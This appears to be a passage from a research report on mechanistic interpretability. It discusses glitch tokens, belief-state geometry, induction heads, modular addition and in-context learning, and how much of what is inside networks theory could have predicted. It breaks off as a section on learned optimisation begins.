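The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it, and count its characters, and called an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary qualified. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. For between 15% and 29% of these glitch tokens, the models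 failed only the counting task. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 22,026 entries and the 70-billion-parameter version on 15,878 of the same vocabulary, so the test partly measures general ability.

Their repair method replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. For example, a model asked about "fortawesome", a single token, described a game about building forts. Asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. This is consistent with the fault lying in the single token's vectors, since spelling the string another way avoids using them.

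Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token repaired 37% of glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. In Qwen, for example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the merge that creates "rastructure" also prevents it from forming "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues instead searched for the best replacement spelling for each glitch token and used it only where that token occurred. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones.

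That success rate partly reflects the search, which chose spellings by testing them on the same three kinds of task, worded differently. In a more independent check on exact copying, code completion and questions about names, average accuracy on text with glitch tokens rose from 45% to 68%. Splitting each token into the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built it repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models, even when the change didn't affect any other token. Many of the failures therefore persist when the model receives familiar pieces, so an untrained vector can't explain them.

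Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposed a score for detecting glitch tokens that uses only the output embedding matrix and needs no prompts. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it found a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported widely, which is encouraging but a weak test of whether it finds unknown ones. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. One describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, but that may have a different cause, since failures on repeated text can also be related to attention sinks.

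### What someone could have worked out

Someone could have found the vocabulary entries that get no training without looking inside a trained network, by running the tokenizer over the training text and counting how often each entry appears. Nobody could have predicted superposition or attention sinks that specifically by reasoning.

UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text as bytes, never uses thirteen of the 256 byte values. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for every byte value, so anyone who knew the standard could have named thirteen untrained tokens in advance, without any counting. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of the fifty tokens closest to the centre of GPT-J's embeddings includes all thirteen, shown as unreadable symbols.

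Researchers had also published most of the explanation. Bostrom and Durrett pointed out in 2020 that byte-pair encoding leaves junk entries in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that training pushes embeddings in a common direction. Land and Bartolo based their method for tied embeddings on this idea.

The earliest and most specific result came from Gao and colleagues in 2019, four years before " SolidGoldMagikarp" became known. They analysed the output embedding of a word that never occurs in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the embedding further in that direction always lowers the loss, so the objective doesn't limit how far it drifts. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that they had no good argument for why the odd tokens lay where they did. Gao and colleagues' result would have supplied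 part of one for GPT-2, which uses the same embeddings for input and output.

The common drift therefore belongs in the "overlooked" grade. The existence of tokens that a finished model can't repeat is closer to "unassembled", since the junk entries, the mismatched text and the gradient were all public, but nobody seems to have combined them into a warning about GPT-2 or GPT-3. One likely reason is that developers treated the vocabulary as a finished part they could take from another project, as the makers of GPT-J and OLMo did. A few hundred wasted entries also have too little effect on average loss to have prompted anyone to look.

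A later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins's post warned against hindsight, noting that the phenomenon was not obvious when they found it and stopped seeming surprising only once people understood the mechanism. The warning applies more to what the models did with the untrained entries than to the entries themselves, which anyone could have listed by counting how often each one appeared in the training text. Someone who knew that an input vector was untrained could have predicted some kind of failure, but not insults, or that ChatGPT would turn " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

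That behaviour also had a pattern. A user in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* reported that ChatGPT and another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, both reliably returned "distribute", while text-davinci-002 returned "disperse" and code-davinci-002 often produced both words. The user treated these answers as a way to tell which models were related. If related models inherit nearly the same untrained vector, they would tend to process it in similar ways. But predicting the exact word would require knowing the vector's random starting value and everything that training had done to the rest of the network, which amounts to rerunning the training. The particular behaviour should therefore be graded "unstated", and that grade will probably not change.

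## Mechanisms that theory predicted before they were seen

A list of surprises can't show how often reasoning from first principles fails, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. One of these was so detailed that researchers could draw the expected pattern before looking for it. Some other apparent predictions were explanations of something already seen, and others have held up only in small models.

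### Edge filters in image networks

The first layer of an image network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. When the network learns from photographs, many of these filters come to respond to edges, each at one angle. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus (2014) saw edge detectors in the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

Research on the brain had produced similar filters in 1996. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a patch of a photograph $I(x,y)$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by an amount $a_i$. They searched for the patterns that minimise

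$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. In the other term, $S$ is a function such as $\log(1+x^2)$, which penalizes using many patterns weakly more than using a few strongly. The constants $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ set the strength of this penalty.

Olshausen and Field required sparsity because an edge involves many pixels at once. Principal component analysis, which uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. Its patterns are much the same for noise with the frequencies of a photograph but no edges.

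They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. Most of the patterns ended up confined to one part of the patch, with one orientation and one scale. Simple cells in the visual cortex have the same three properties, and the measurements roughly agreed. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5.

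Olshausen and Field's sparse coding result explained an old observation about the brain, since neuroscientists already knew about simple cells. It preceded AlexNet by sixteen years, but Olshausen and Field made no claim about image classifiers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes training AlexNet to raise the probability of the correct label for each photograph, an objective that doesn't reward reconstruction or sparsity. To predict AlexNet's filters from sparse coding, someone would have had to assume that the statistics of photographs shape the first layer regardless of the task.

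Sparse coding's prediction of Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade out away from the centre, holds up fairly well in networks trained on natural images. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that such networks tend to learn either Gabor filters or colour blobs, regardless of the exact objective or dataset. Olshausen and Field modelled only brightness, so their sparse coding result doesn't cover colour blobs. In the network studied in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), the 48 filters that best fitted Gabor functions had an average correlation of 0.93 with them. The network had an extra layer in front that removed other kinds of filter from the comparison.

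Trained networks do not always develop the oriented edge filters that theory predicted. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examined networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. Their first layers contained patches of contrasting colours instead of oriented edges, and their filters scored almost the same as those of random networks on a measure of how Gabor-like they were.

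Nobody has fully explained how training a classifier produces edge filters. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) notes that independent component analysis, a simpler method that needs no labels, also finds them in photographs. In three deep networks, rough versions of the filters appeared during training as rare large values increasingly dominated the first layer's outputs. This suggests that sparsity plays a part even when the training objective doesn't include it.

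### A fractal from a three-state process

Belief-state geometry is a much more precise prediction, and comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what a predictor must remember about the past. An optimal predictor has to distinguish between two pasts if they imply different probabilities for the future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to transformers trained on artificial sequences, including some from a process called Mess3.

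Mess3 is a hidden Markov model, a process in which an observer sees the emitted letters but not the states. It has three states, and each state usually emits a different one of the letters A, B and C. At every step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the usual letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

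The observer's best strategy is to keep a belief $\boldsymbol{\eta}$, a list of probabilities for the three states, and to update it by Bayes' rule after each letter $x$:

$$\boldsymbol{\eta}' = \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. For example, the entry for staying in the state that favours A and emitting A is $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

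| Letters seen | Belief in the three states | Probability that A, B or C comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| B, A | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

Because the three probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Any letter can follow any other, so the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal, containing copies of itself within copies. Its exact shape follows from the matrices, without reference to any neural network.

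Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions to predict the next letter. They fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the three probabilities that make up each belief, and the mapped points closely resembled the predicted fractal. To check that the fitting had not created the pattern, they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, and the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was still there when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It emerged gradually during training.

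The table shows a weakness in this test. The probability of each letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours it, so a model that represented only next-letter probabilities would contain the same fractal at about two thirds of the size. Shai and colleagues also used a process that avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

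For this process, distances between points in the model matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit probabilities, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. The model kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next bit but would need to predict later ones.

The theory did not predict the whole result. Shai and colleagues found the pattern for the random bits only when they combined the activations of all the layers, not in any single layer. Optimal prediction requires the information to be available, but it doesn't determine where a transformer keeps it or whether the representation is linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts these bits perfectly, in which the beliefs have no linear form.

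Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found something that the original prediction had missed. In a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3, the residual stream formed the expected fractal after the feed-forward block, but a different fractal between the attention block and the feed-forward block. They explained it by asking how well attention alone could do. Bayes' rule combines pieces of evidence by multiplication, while attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. This gives

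$$\boldsymbol{\pi} + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \boldsymbol{\pi}\big]$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the belief before any letters, and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current state $S_d$ for someone who saw only the letter $z_s$ at position $s$. With the numbers used above, the sequence A, A gives the state that favours A a value of 1.29. That can't be a probability, so the feed-forward block has to bend the result back into the triangle.

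The formula also implies that a letter's influence should shrink by a constant factor with each step back. The trained model's attention weights followed this pattern closely and depended very little on which letters it had read. The intermediate fractal was therefore a bottom-up discovery, but Piotrowski and colleagues could derive it once they included the limits of attention in the theory.

### Looking for beliefs in language models

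Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs about the same process they had trained their transformers on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead tested six ready-made language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, from which it could learn the pattern. They used 40 such processes and designed 30 of them themselves, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data.

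Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. The values were very low for shuffled and random beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained information about the beliefs that a linear readout of the next-letter probabilities could not recover.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations to represent a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. Edits in early layers often failed because later layers restored the original signal, an effect the researchers compare with self-repair.

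These results support the theory in models that nobody built to test it, but they don't show that the models track beliefs perfectly. On four representative processes, the largest Qwen model predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. The edits changed next-letter probabilities as well as beliefs, so it is unclear how much the extra information in the beliefs affects later predictions. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that are fairly predictable and have a distinctive geometry.

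Ordinary text poses a harder problem because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state. As Gemma 2 2B generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction either stayed the same, with probability 0.95, or moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text, with no information about the ring.

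A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model reached 0.41 on the same text, although it had been trained on text where the same eight directions followed random jumps instead of a ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only a small part from having learned their order. The planted variable had only a weak effect on each token, which may partly explain the low score.

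The average activations for the eight directions gave clearer evidence of the ring. Jerpelea fitted a circle to these averages for each of the 2,520 ways of arranging eight items on a ring. The true order fitted best, but not in either of two control models.

Searches without a planted variable have found less. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for groups of latents whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Such a shape can also arise when several latents cover different ranges of one variable, so it is weak evidence by itself.

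### A linear board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They did not give it the board or the rules. Probes with a hidden layer could accurately recover whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did so poorly. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board.

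This seemed to be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, a general conjecture that networks represent features as directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) suspected that the earlier probes had looked for the wrong feature. They trained linear probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were very accurate. Adding or subtracting the corresponding directions also changed which moves the model predicted.

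The choice of feature affects whether a weighted sum can give a piece's colour. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black piece and $-1$ for a white one, and let $m$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Ownership is then $o = cm$, and the colour is $c = om$. If the model stores $o$ and $m$ as separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives the colour in every case, because the colour is their product.

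The linear hypothesis correctly predicted that the representation would be linear, even though the available evidence suggested otherwise. It did not predict what the model would represent, which makes it hard to refute, because a failed linear probe can always mean that someone chose the wrong feature. The successful edits make the Othello result more convincing than probes alone would.

Shai and colleagues later pointed out that optimal prediction explains why a model would represent the board, since the position determines which moves can follow. But storing a probability for every possible Othello position would take far more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would have to compress this information, and their theory doesn't yet describe how.

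### Induction heads in small and large models

If a text mentions "Maria Silva" and later "Maria" again, a language model can use an induction head to predict "Silva". The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next.

This takes two steps. In the first layer, the key at "Silva" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains nothing that a later "Maria" could match. A head in an earlier layer must first add information at "Silva" that "Maria" came just before it. An induction head in a later layer can then match the second "Maria" with that information, attend to "Silva", and raise its logit.

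Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found this mechanism by taking apart models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues (2022) then looked for it in larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and found heads that behaved the same way. The heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

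Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of this ability. In small attention-only models, they could test this by changing the architecture or removing heads. For large models with feed-forward blocks, their evidence was mostly correlational.

Researchers correctly predicted that large models would have induction heads, but mainly because they had already found them in small ones. Someone could have designed an induction head on paper, using only the attention formula and the fact that text repeats itself. That design would show that a transformer can contain an induction head, but not that training will produce one or that it will matter as much as Olsson and colleagues proposed.

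### Modular addition, explained afterwards

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock: nine hours after eight o'clock is five o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, then examined its weights and activations. They found that it represents each number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$. It combines two numbers with identities such as

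$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The logit for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, one for each frequency $\omega$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The clock example shows why the network needs several frequencies. With $k=1$ alone, the right answer, five o'clock, scores 1, while four and six o'clock score 0.87. Adding $k=5$ raises the right answer's score to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, now three and seven o'clock, score 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the lead would be only about 0.0015.

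This lead is called the margin. Later in 2023, Morwani and colleagues showed that cosines give the largest possible margin for weights of a given size. Training with a very weak penalty on large weights tends towards such solutions. Their theorem covers a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs.

Morwani and colleagues already knew about the cosines, but their derivation suggests that someone could have predicted them before examining a trained network. Their theorem doesn't exactly match the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, however. The network in the theorem needs every frequency to reach the largest margin, while the transformer relied on five. The theorem also uses a different measure of weight size from ordinary weight decay.

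### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer does this by running gradient descent, the usual training method, inside its layers.

Their starting point is a simple calculation. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)$ related by an unknown matrix $W$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with step size $\eta$, leads to this prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}_q$:

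$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_q)\,\mathbf{y}_i$$

An attention head without softmax computes the same sum if its query is $\mathbf{x}_q$, its keys are the $\mathbf{x}_i$ and its values are the $\mathbf{y}_i$. Several layers can perform several steps. Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks and reported strong evidence that the models had learned this construction. Deeper models learned an accelerated version.

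The calculation shows what attention can do, but not what it learns to do in training. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes this distinction and notes that the evidence for learned gradient descent comes from models trained on random linear regression problems.

Even for in-context linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient. Such a method can reduce error faster than ordinary gradient descent. If gradient descent halves an error of 0.1 at each step, two steps reduce it to 0.025, while a second-order method that squares the error at each step reduces it to 0.0001.

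The evidence for the proposal is weaker in models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that earlier experiments had trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability while learning to predict text. Reordering the examples often changes a pretrained model's answers, although it doesn't change the sum above. When Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the two behaved differently across datasets and numbers of examples.

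Other researchers had reported that in-context learning and gradient descent change a pretrained model's activations in similar ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found comparable similarity scores in untrained models, which can't learn from examples, so those scores can't show that a model is using gradient descent.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) develops the idea further, proposing that transformers may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent suited to softmax attention. Balcells and colleagues instead propose that the model performs Bayesian inference about the process that generated the prompt. They did not test gradient descent, and both accounts could be true, since a model could use some version of gradient descent to approximate the Bayesian answer.

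### What the successful predictions had in common

Most of the accurate predictions concern problems whose best solution researchers could calculate. Shai and colleagues knew the correct belief for every possible input, and their networks were small enough, and trained for long enough, to come close to optimal prediction. Morwani and colleagues could prove which weights give the largest margin. Nobody can calculate the best solution for ordinary text. Jerpelea notes that people would not need language models if they could write down the hidden processes behind English.

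Edge filters are a partial exception. Nobody had calculated the best first layer for classifying photographs, and the prediction came from sparse coding, which solved a different problem. It worked because edges are so prominent in photographs that quite different learning methods produce edge filters. The prediction also concerned the layer closest to the data, where knowledge of the images is most useful.

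Theories of deep learning depend on assumptions that make a problem solvable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of very wide networks whose features barely change during training. A theorem about such networks may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns features.

The belief-state prediction was also easier to test because it was precise. The fractal specified where each input should fall in the triangle, so a network that organised its inputs differently would have contradicted the prediction. The linear representation hypothesis was less specific, so researchers could try another feature after the original probes failed on Othello-GPT.

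Researchers still disagree about whether trained transformers use in-context gradient descent, even though it had an explicit formula and was studied in a small setting with a known optimum. Different algorithms can reach nearly the same answer to a regression problem, so knowing the best answer doesn't settle how a network computes it. Belief states present the same difficulty. Shai and colleagues predicted what their networks would represent, but they did not test how the networks update it. Piotrowski and colleagues had to examine the networks' internals to find the update steps, and they found the fractal there, which nobody had expected.

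## How much will reasoning from first principles miss?

The five surprises differ in how close anyone came to predicting them and how well researchers understand them now. In the table below, an explanation counts as tested if somebody changed the suspected cause, or measured it separately, and checked whether the effect followed.

| Surprise | Grade | First sighting to tested explanation | Is the explanation settled? | What could someone have derived? |
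|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Unassembled | 2016 to 2022 (6 years) | In toy models; the share of each cause in large models is unknown | The tendency, but not which neurons |
| Attention sinks | Unassembled | 2019 to 2024 (5 years) | Mostly for why they exist, less for how each model builds them | The need for a way to attend to nothing, but not how training would meet it |
| Massive activations | Closest to unstated | 2021 to 2024 (3 years) | Partly; why they occupy single channels is open | That they would work, but not that training would produce them |
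| Self-repair | Unassembled | 2022 to 2023 (1 year) | No; it has several causes, in varying shares | The tendency, but not which components |
| Glitch tokens | Overlooked (the drift), unassembled (the failures), unstated (the odd outputs) | 2023 to 2024 (1 year) | Mostly for rare tokens, not for common ones that fail | Which entries get no training, but not what the model does with them |

The dates are rough. Sharkey and colleagues cite a report of polysemantic neurons from 2015, which would add a year to the first row. They also cite theoretical work from 1981 in which Hinton suggested that a network's representations need not line up with single neurons.

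The gaps get shorter down the table, but this is weak evidence that researchers are getting faster. The two shortest gaps end in explanations that cover only part of the effect. A recent surprise that still had no tested explanation would also have been a poor choice for a detailed case study.

The last column shows a more regular pattern. In every row, reasoning could have supplied something general but not the details.

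### Why people missed them

Engineers usually justify the parts of a transformer one at a time, but several of the surprises come from how parts interact. The spike in Llama, for example, comes from feed-forward blocks, the residual stream, normalisation and attention acting together. Glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, which different people had often chosen at different times. Even six design choices give 15 pairs and 20 triples to think through.

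Two of the surprises depend on features of networks that theorists had left out to simplify their models. A linear network never benefits from superposition, and a network with random starting weights has no massive activations. Theorists can't just drop these simplifications, because they make the calculations possible. Zhao tracks the assumptions behind each theory of deep learning and the phenomena it leaves out. Anyone who wants to use a theorem to make a forecast would also need to know both.

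Expectations borrowed from human engineering were misleading too. Engineers tend to give each part one job and expect a machine to fail without an important part. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this clean signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which few programmers would do on purpose. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about modular addition, which people might do with simple carries but a small transformer did with trigonometry. For some tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, people have no method of their own that they could expect a network to use.

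Some of the missing knowledge had already been published in other fields. Work on compressed sensing was relevant to superposition, and the UTF-8 standard was relevant to glitch tokens. Even researchers who studied network internals did not always read one another's work. Barez and colleagues note that language and vision researchers asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated their work as separate lines of research.

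Finally, the training loss did not reveal these mechanisms. Suppose a glitch token occurs once in ten million tokens and raises the loss by 15 each time. The average loss then rises by 0.0000015, far too little to notice. The loss doesn't reveal sinks and spikes either, because models trained with and without them can predict text about equally well.

Researchers could have learned more from other fields by reading more widely, and better theory might help them predict how a network's parts interact. But neither would have made the loss more informative about how a network works, so some mechanisms would probably have stayed hidden until somebody looked inside a network or used it in a new way.

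### Why the five cases cannot give a rate

A list of surprises leaves out whatever people predicted, so these five can't show that reasoning from first principles misses most of what a network contains. Similarly, a file of complaints about late trains can't show what share of trains run late, because it leaves out the ones that ran on time.

Adding the successful predictions doesn't fix this, because somebody chose those for being successful. Five misses and five successes would give a success rate of 50%. If someone searched more thoroughly and found five more successes, the rate would rise to 67%, although nothing about neural networks would have changed.

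Even a fair sample of five would say little. Suppose someone drew five mechanisms at random from everything inside a network and found that nobody had predicted any of them. If the true share of predicted mechanisms is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^5$. The largest $p$ that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

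Theorists could therefore be predicting up to 45% of mechanisms and still miss all five. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would require drawing 29 mechanisms, none of which anyone had predicted.

### A tally on a list that nobody compiled for surprise

A better starting point is a list made for another purpose. Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer has a long section on behaviours that researchers had discovered inside transformer language models. They don't say which of these anyone had predicted. The following division of that section into twenty findings and the judgement of each are this report's own and purely illustrative.

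Under the strict standard, a finding counts as predicted only if, before anyone saw it in a transformer language model, someone had claimed on record that networks would contain it. Under the loose standard, it also counts if a short argument from the architecture, the objective and common knowledge about text would have led to it.

| Verdict | Findings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on record | Heads that attend to a fixed relative position; neurons for a single concept; neurons that recur in models with different random starts | 3 |
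| No known prediction, but a short argument was available | Heads that join the pieces of a split word; heads that follow grammatical relations; heads that find earlier copies of a token; copying heads; induction heads; copy suppression heads; heads that specialise in one kind of text; attention sinks; polysemantic neurons; word-pair statistics in the direct path from input to output; components that erase information | 11 |
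| Neither | Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday"; neurons that control attention to the sink; exponential growth of the residual stream; outlier channels and massive activations; the circuit for choosing between two names; the two-stage recall of facts | 6 |

The strict standard gives 3 out of 20, or 15%. The loose standard gives 14 out of 20, or 70%.

The arguments in the middle row are often very short. For example, a tokenizer splits rare words into pieces and a feed-forward block processes one token at a time, so attention has to combine the pieces. Similarly, the direct path from the input embedding to the output depends only on the current token, so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow that one.

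Other cases could easily be judged differently. The objective explains why something should restrain overconfident copying, but perhaps not why an attention head should do it. Someone who moved copy suppression, grammatical heads and specialised heads to the bottom row would get 55%. Someone more generous might argue that text is full of numbers, weekdays and facts, and move both fact recall and the heads that continue sequences up a row, which would give 80%. Anyone who judges such arguments today already knows which mechanisms were found, which probably makes the loose figure too high.

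A theorist can predict a mechanism correctly for the wrong reason. For example, when a model recalls a fact to complete "LeBron James plays the sport of", early feed-forward blocks add information about the player at the last token of his name, and later attention heads extract the sport. A theorist might derive this order from the way attention and feed-forward blocks alternate in a transformer. But Ferrando and colleagues report a similar division between early and late layers in Mamba, an architecture without attention, and suggest that the division may come from the task of modelling language instead.

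The strict figure also depends on what counts as reasoning from first principles. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, they chose a code for positions because they expected, from the design, that it would make it easy to attend by relative position. The other two entries in the top row are closer to extrapolation. Olah and colleagues note that foundational accounts of deep learning often describe a hierarchy of meaningful features, and they based their claim that similar features form in different models on studies of image classifiers. Without these two entries, the strict figure is 1 out of 20.

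### How the answer moves with the counting

One entry in the tally can omit a lot of detail. "Induction heads" doesn't specify which layers the heads are in, how many there are, what form the signal between the two heads takes, or when in training they appear. If every finding had four such details, and nobody could have derived any of them, counting them separately would expand the tally from twenty items to a hundred, and the loose figure would fall from 70% to 14%.

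Merging findings has the opposite effect. Someone could compress the whole list into a few statements, such as that attention heads specialise, neurons respond to patterns in the text, and components work together. Most researchers would have agreed with all of these in advance, so the success rate would be close to 100%.

The result also depends on how much weight each finding gets for its importance. Zeroing a handful of massive activations ruins some models, so an engineer might give that finding as much weight as twenty others. Someone interested in how models learn from a prompt might give the same weight to induction heads.

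| Way of counting | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Every finding counts once | 3 of 20 (15%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Every finding also has four unpredictable details | 3 of 100 (3%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Massive activations count twenty times | 3 of 39 (8%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
| Induction heads count twenty times | 3 of 39 (8%) | 33 of 39 (85%) |

All these figures describe the same twenty findings, so saying that theory predicts some percentage of mechanisms means little without specifying the standard, level of detail and weights used.

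The list of discoveries is also probably biased toward predictable mechanisms, because researchers often look for what they expect, such as attention heads that follow grammar. It leaves out mechanisms that current methods can't find. Nobody knows how many there are, and they may well be the hardest to predict.

### Misses and false alarms

Someone who predicts which mechanisms a network contains can fail to predict one that is present (a miss) or predict one that is absent (a false alarm).

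The share of mechanisms a theorist misses can differ widely from the share of their predictions that are wrong. Suppose a network contains 100 mechanisms. A cautious theorist predicts 20, 18 of which exist. She misses 82% of the mechanisms, but only 10% of her predictions are wrong. A bolder theorist predicts 200, 60 of which exist. He misses only 40% of the mechanisms, but 70% of his predictions are wrong.

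The five surprises are all mechanisms that turned out to be present, so they can show what reasoning from first principles misses, but they can't show how often the mechanisms it predicts turn out to be absent. The tally has the same limit, because it starts from a list of things that researchers found.

False alarms are harder to count. A search may fail because researchers looked for the wrong form of the mechanism, as with the linear board in Othello-GPT, and researchers have little reason to publish failed predictions. Predictions can also be partly right. Ferrando and colleagues report that 1% to 5% of neurons in GPT-2 models with different random starts activate on the same inputs. Some neurons therefore do recur, but a prediction that most would was a false alarm. The result doesn't refute the claim by Olah and colleagues, which was about features and circuits, because those might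 recur even when single neurons don't.

### Arguments about goals and search inside a model

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In some of its best-known arguments, researchers infer a model's internal structure from its training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

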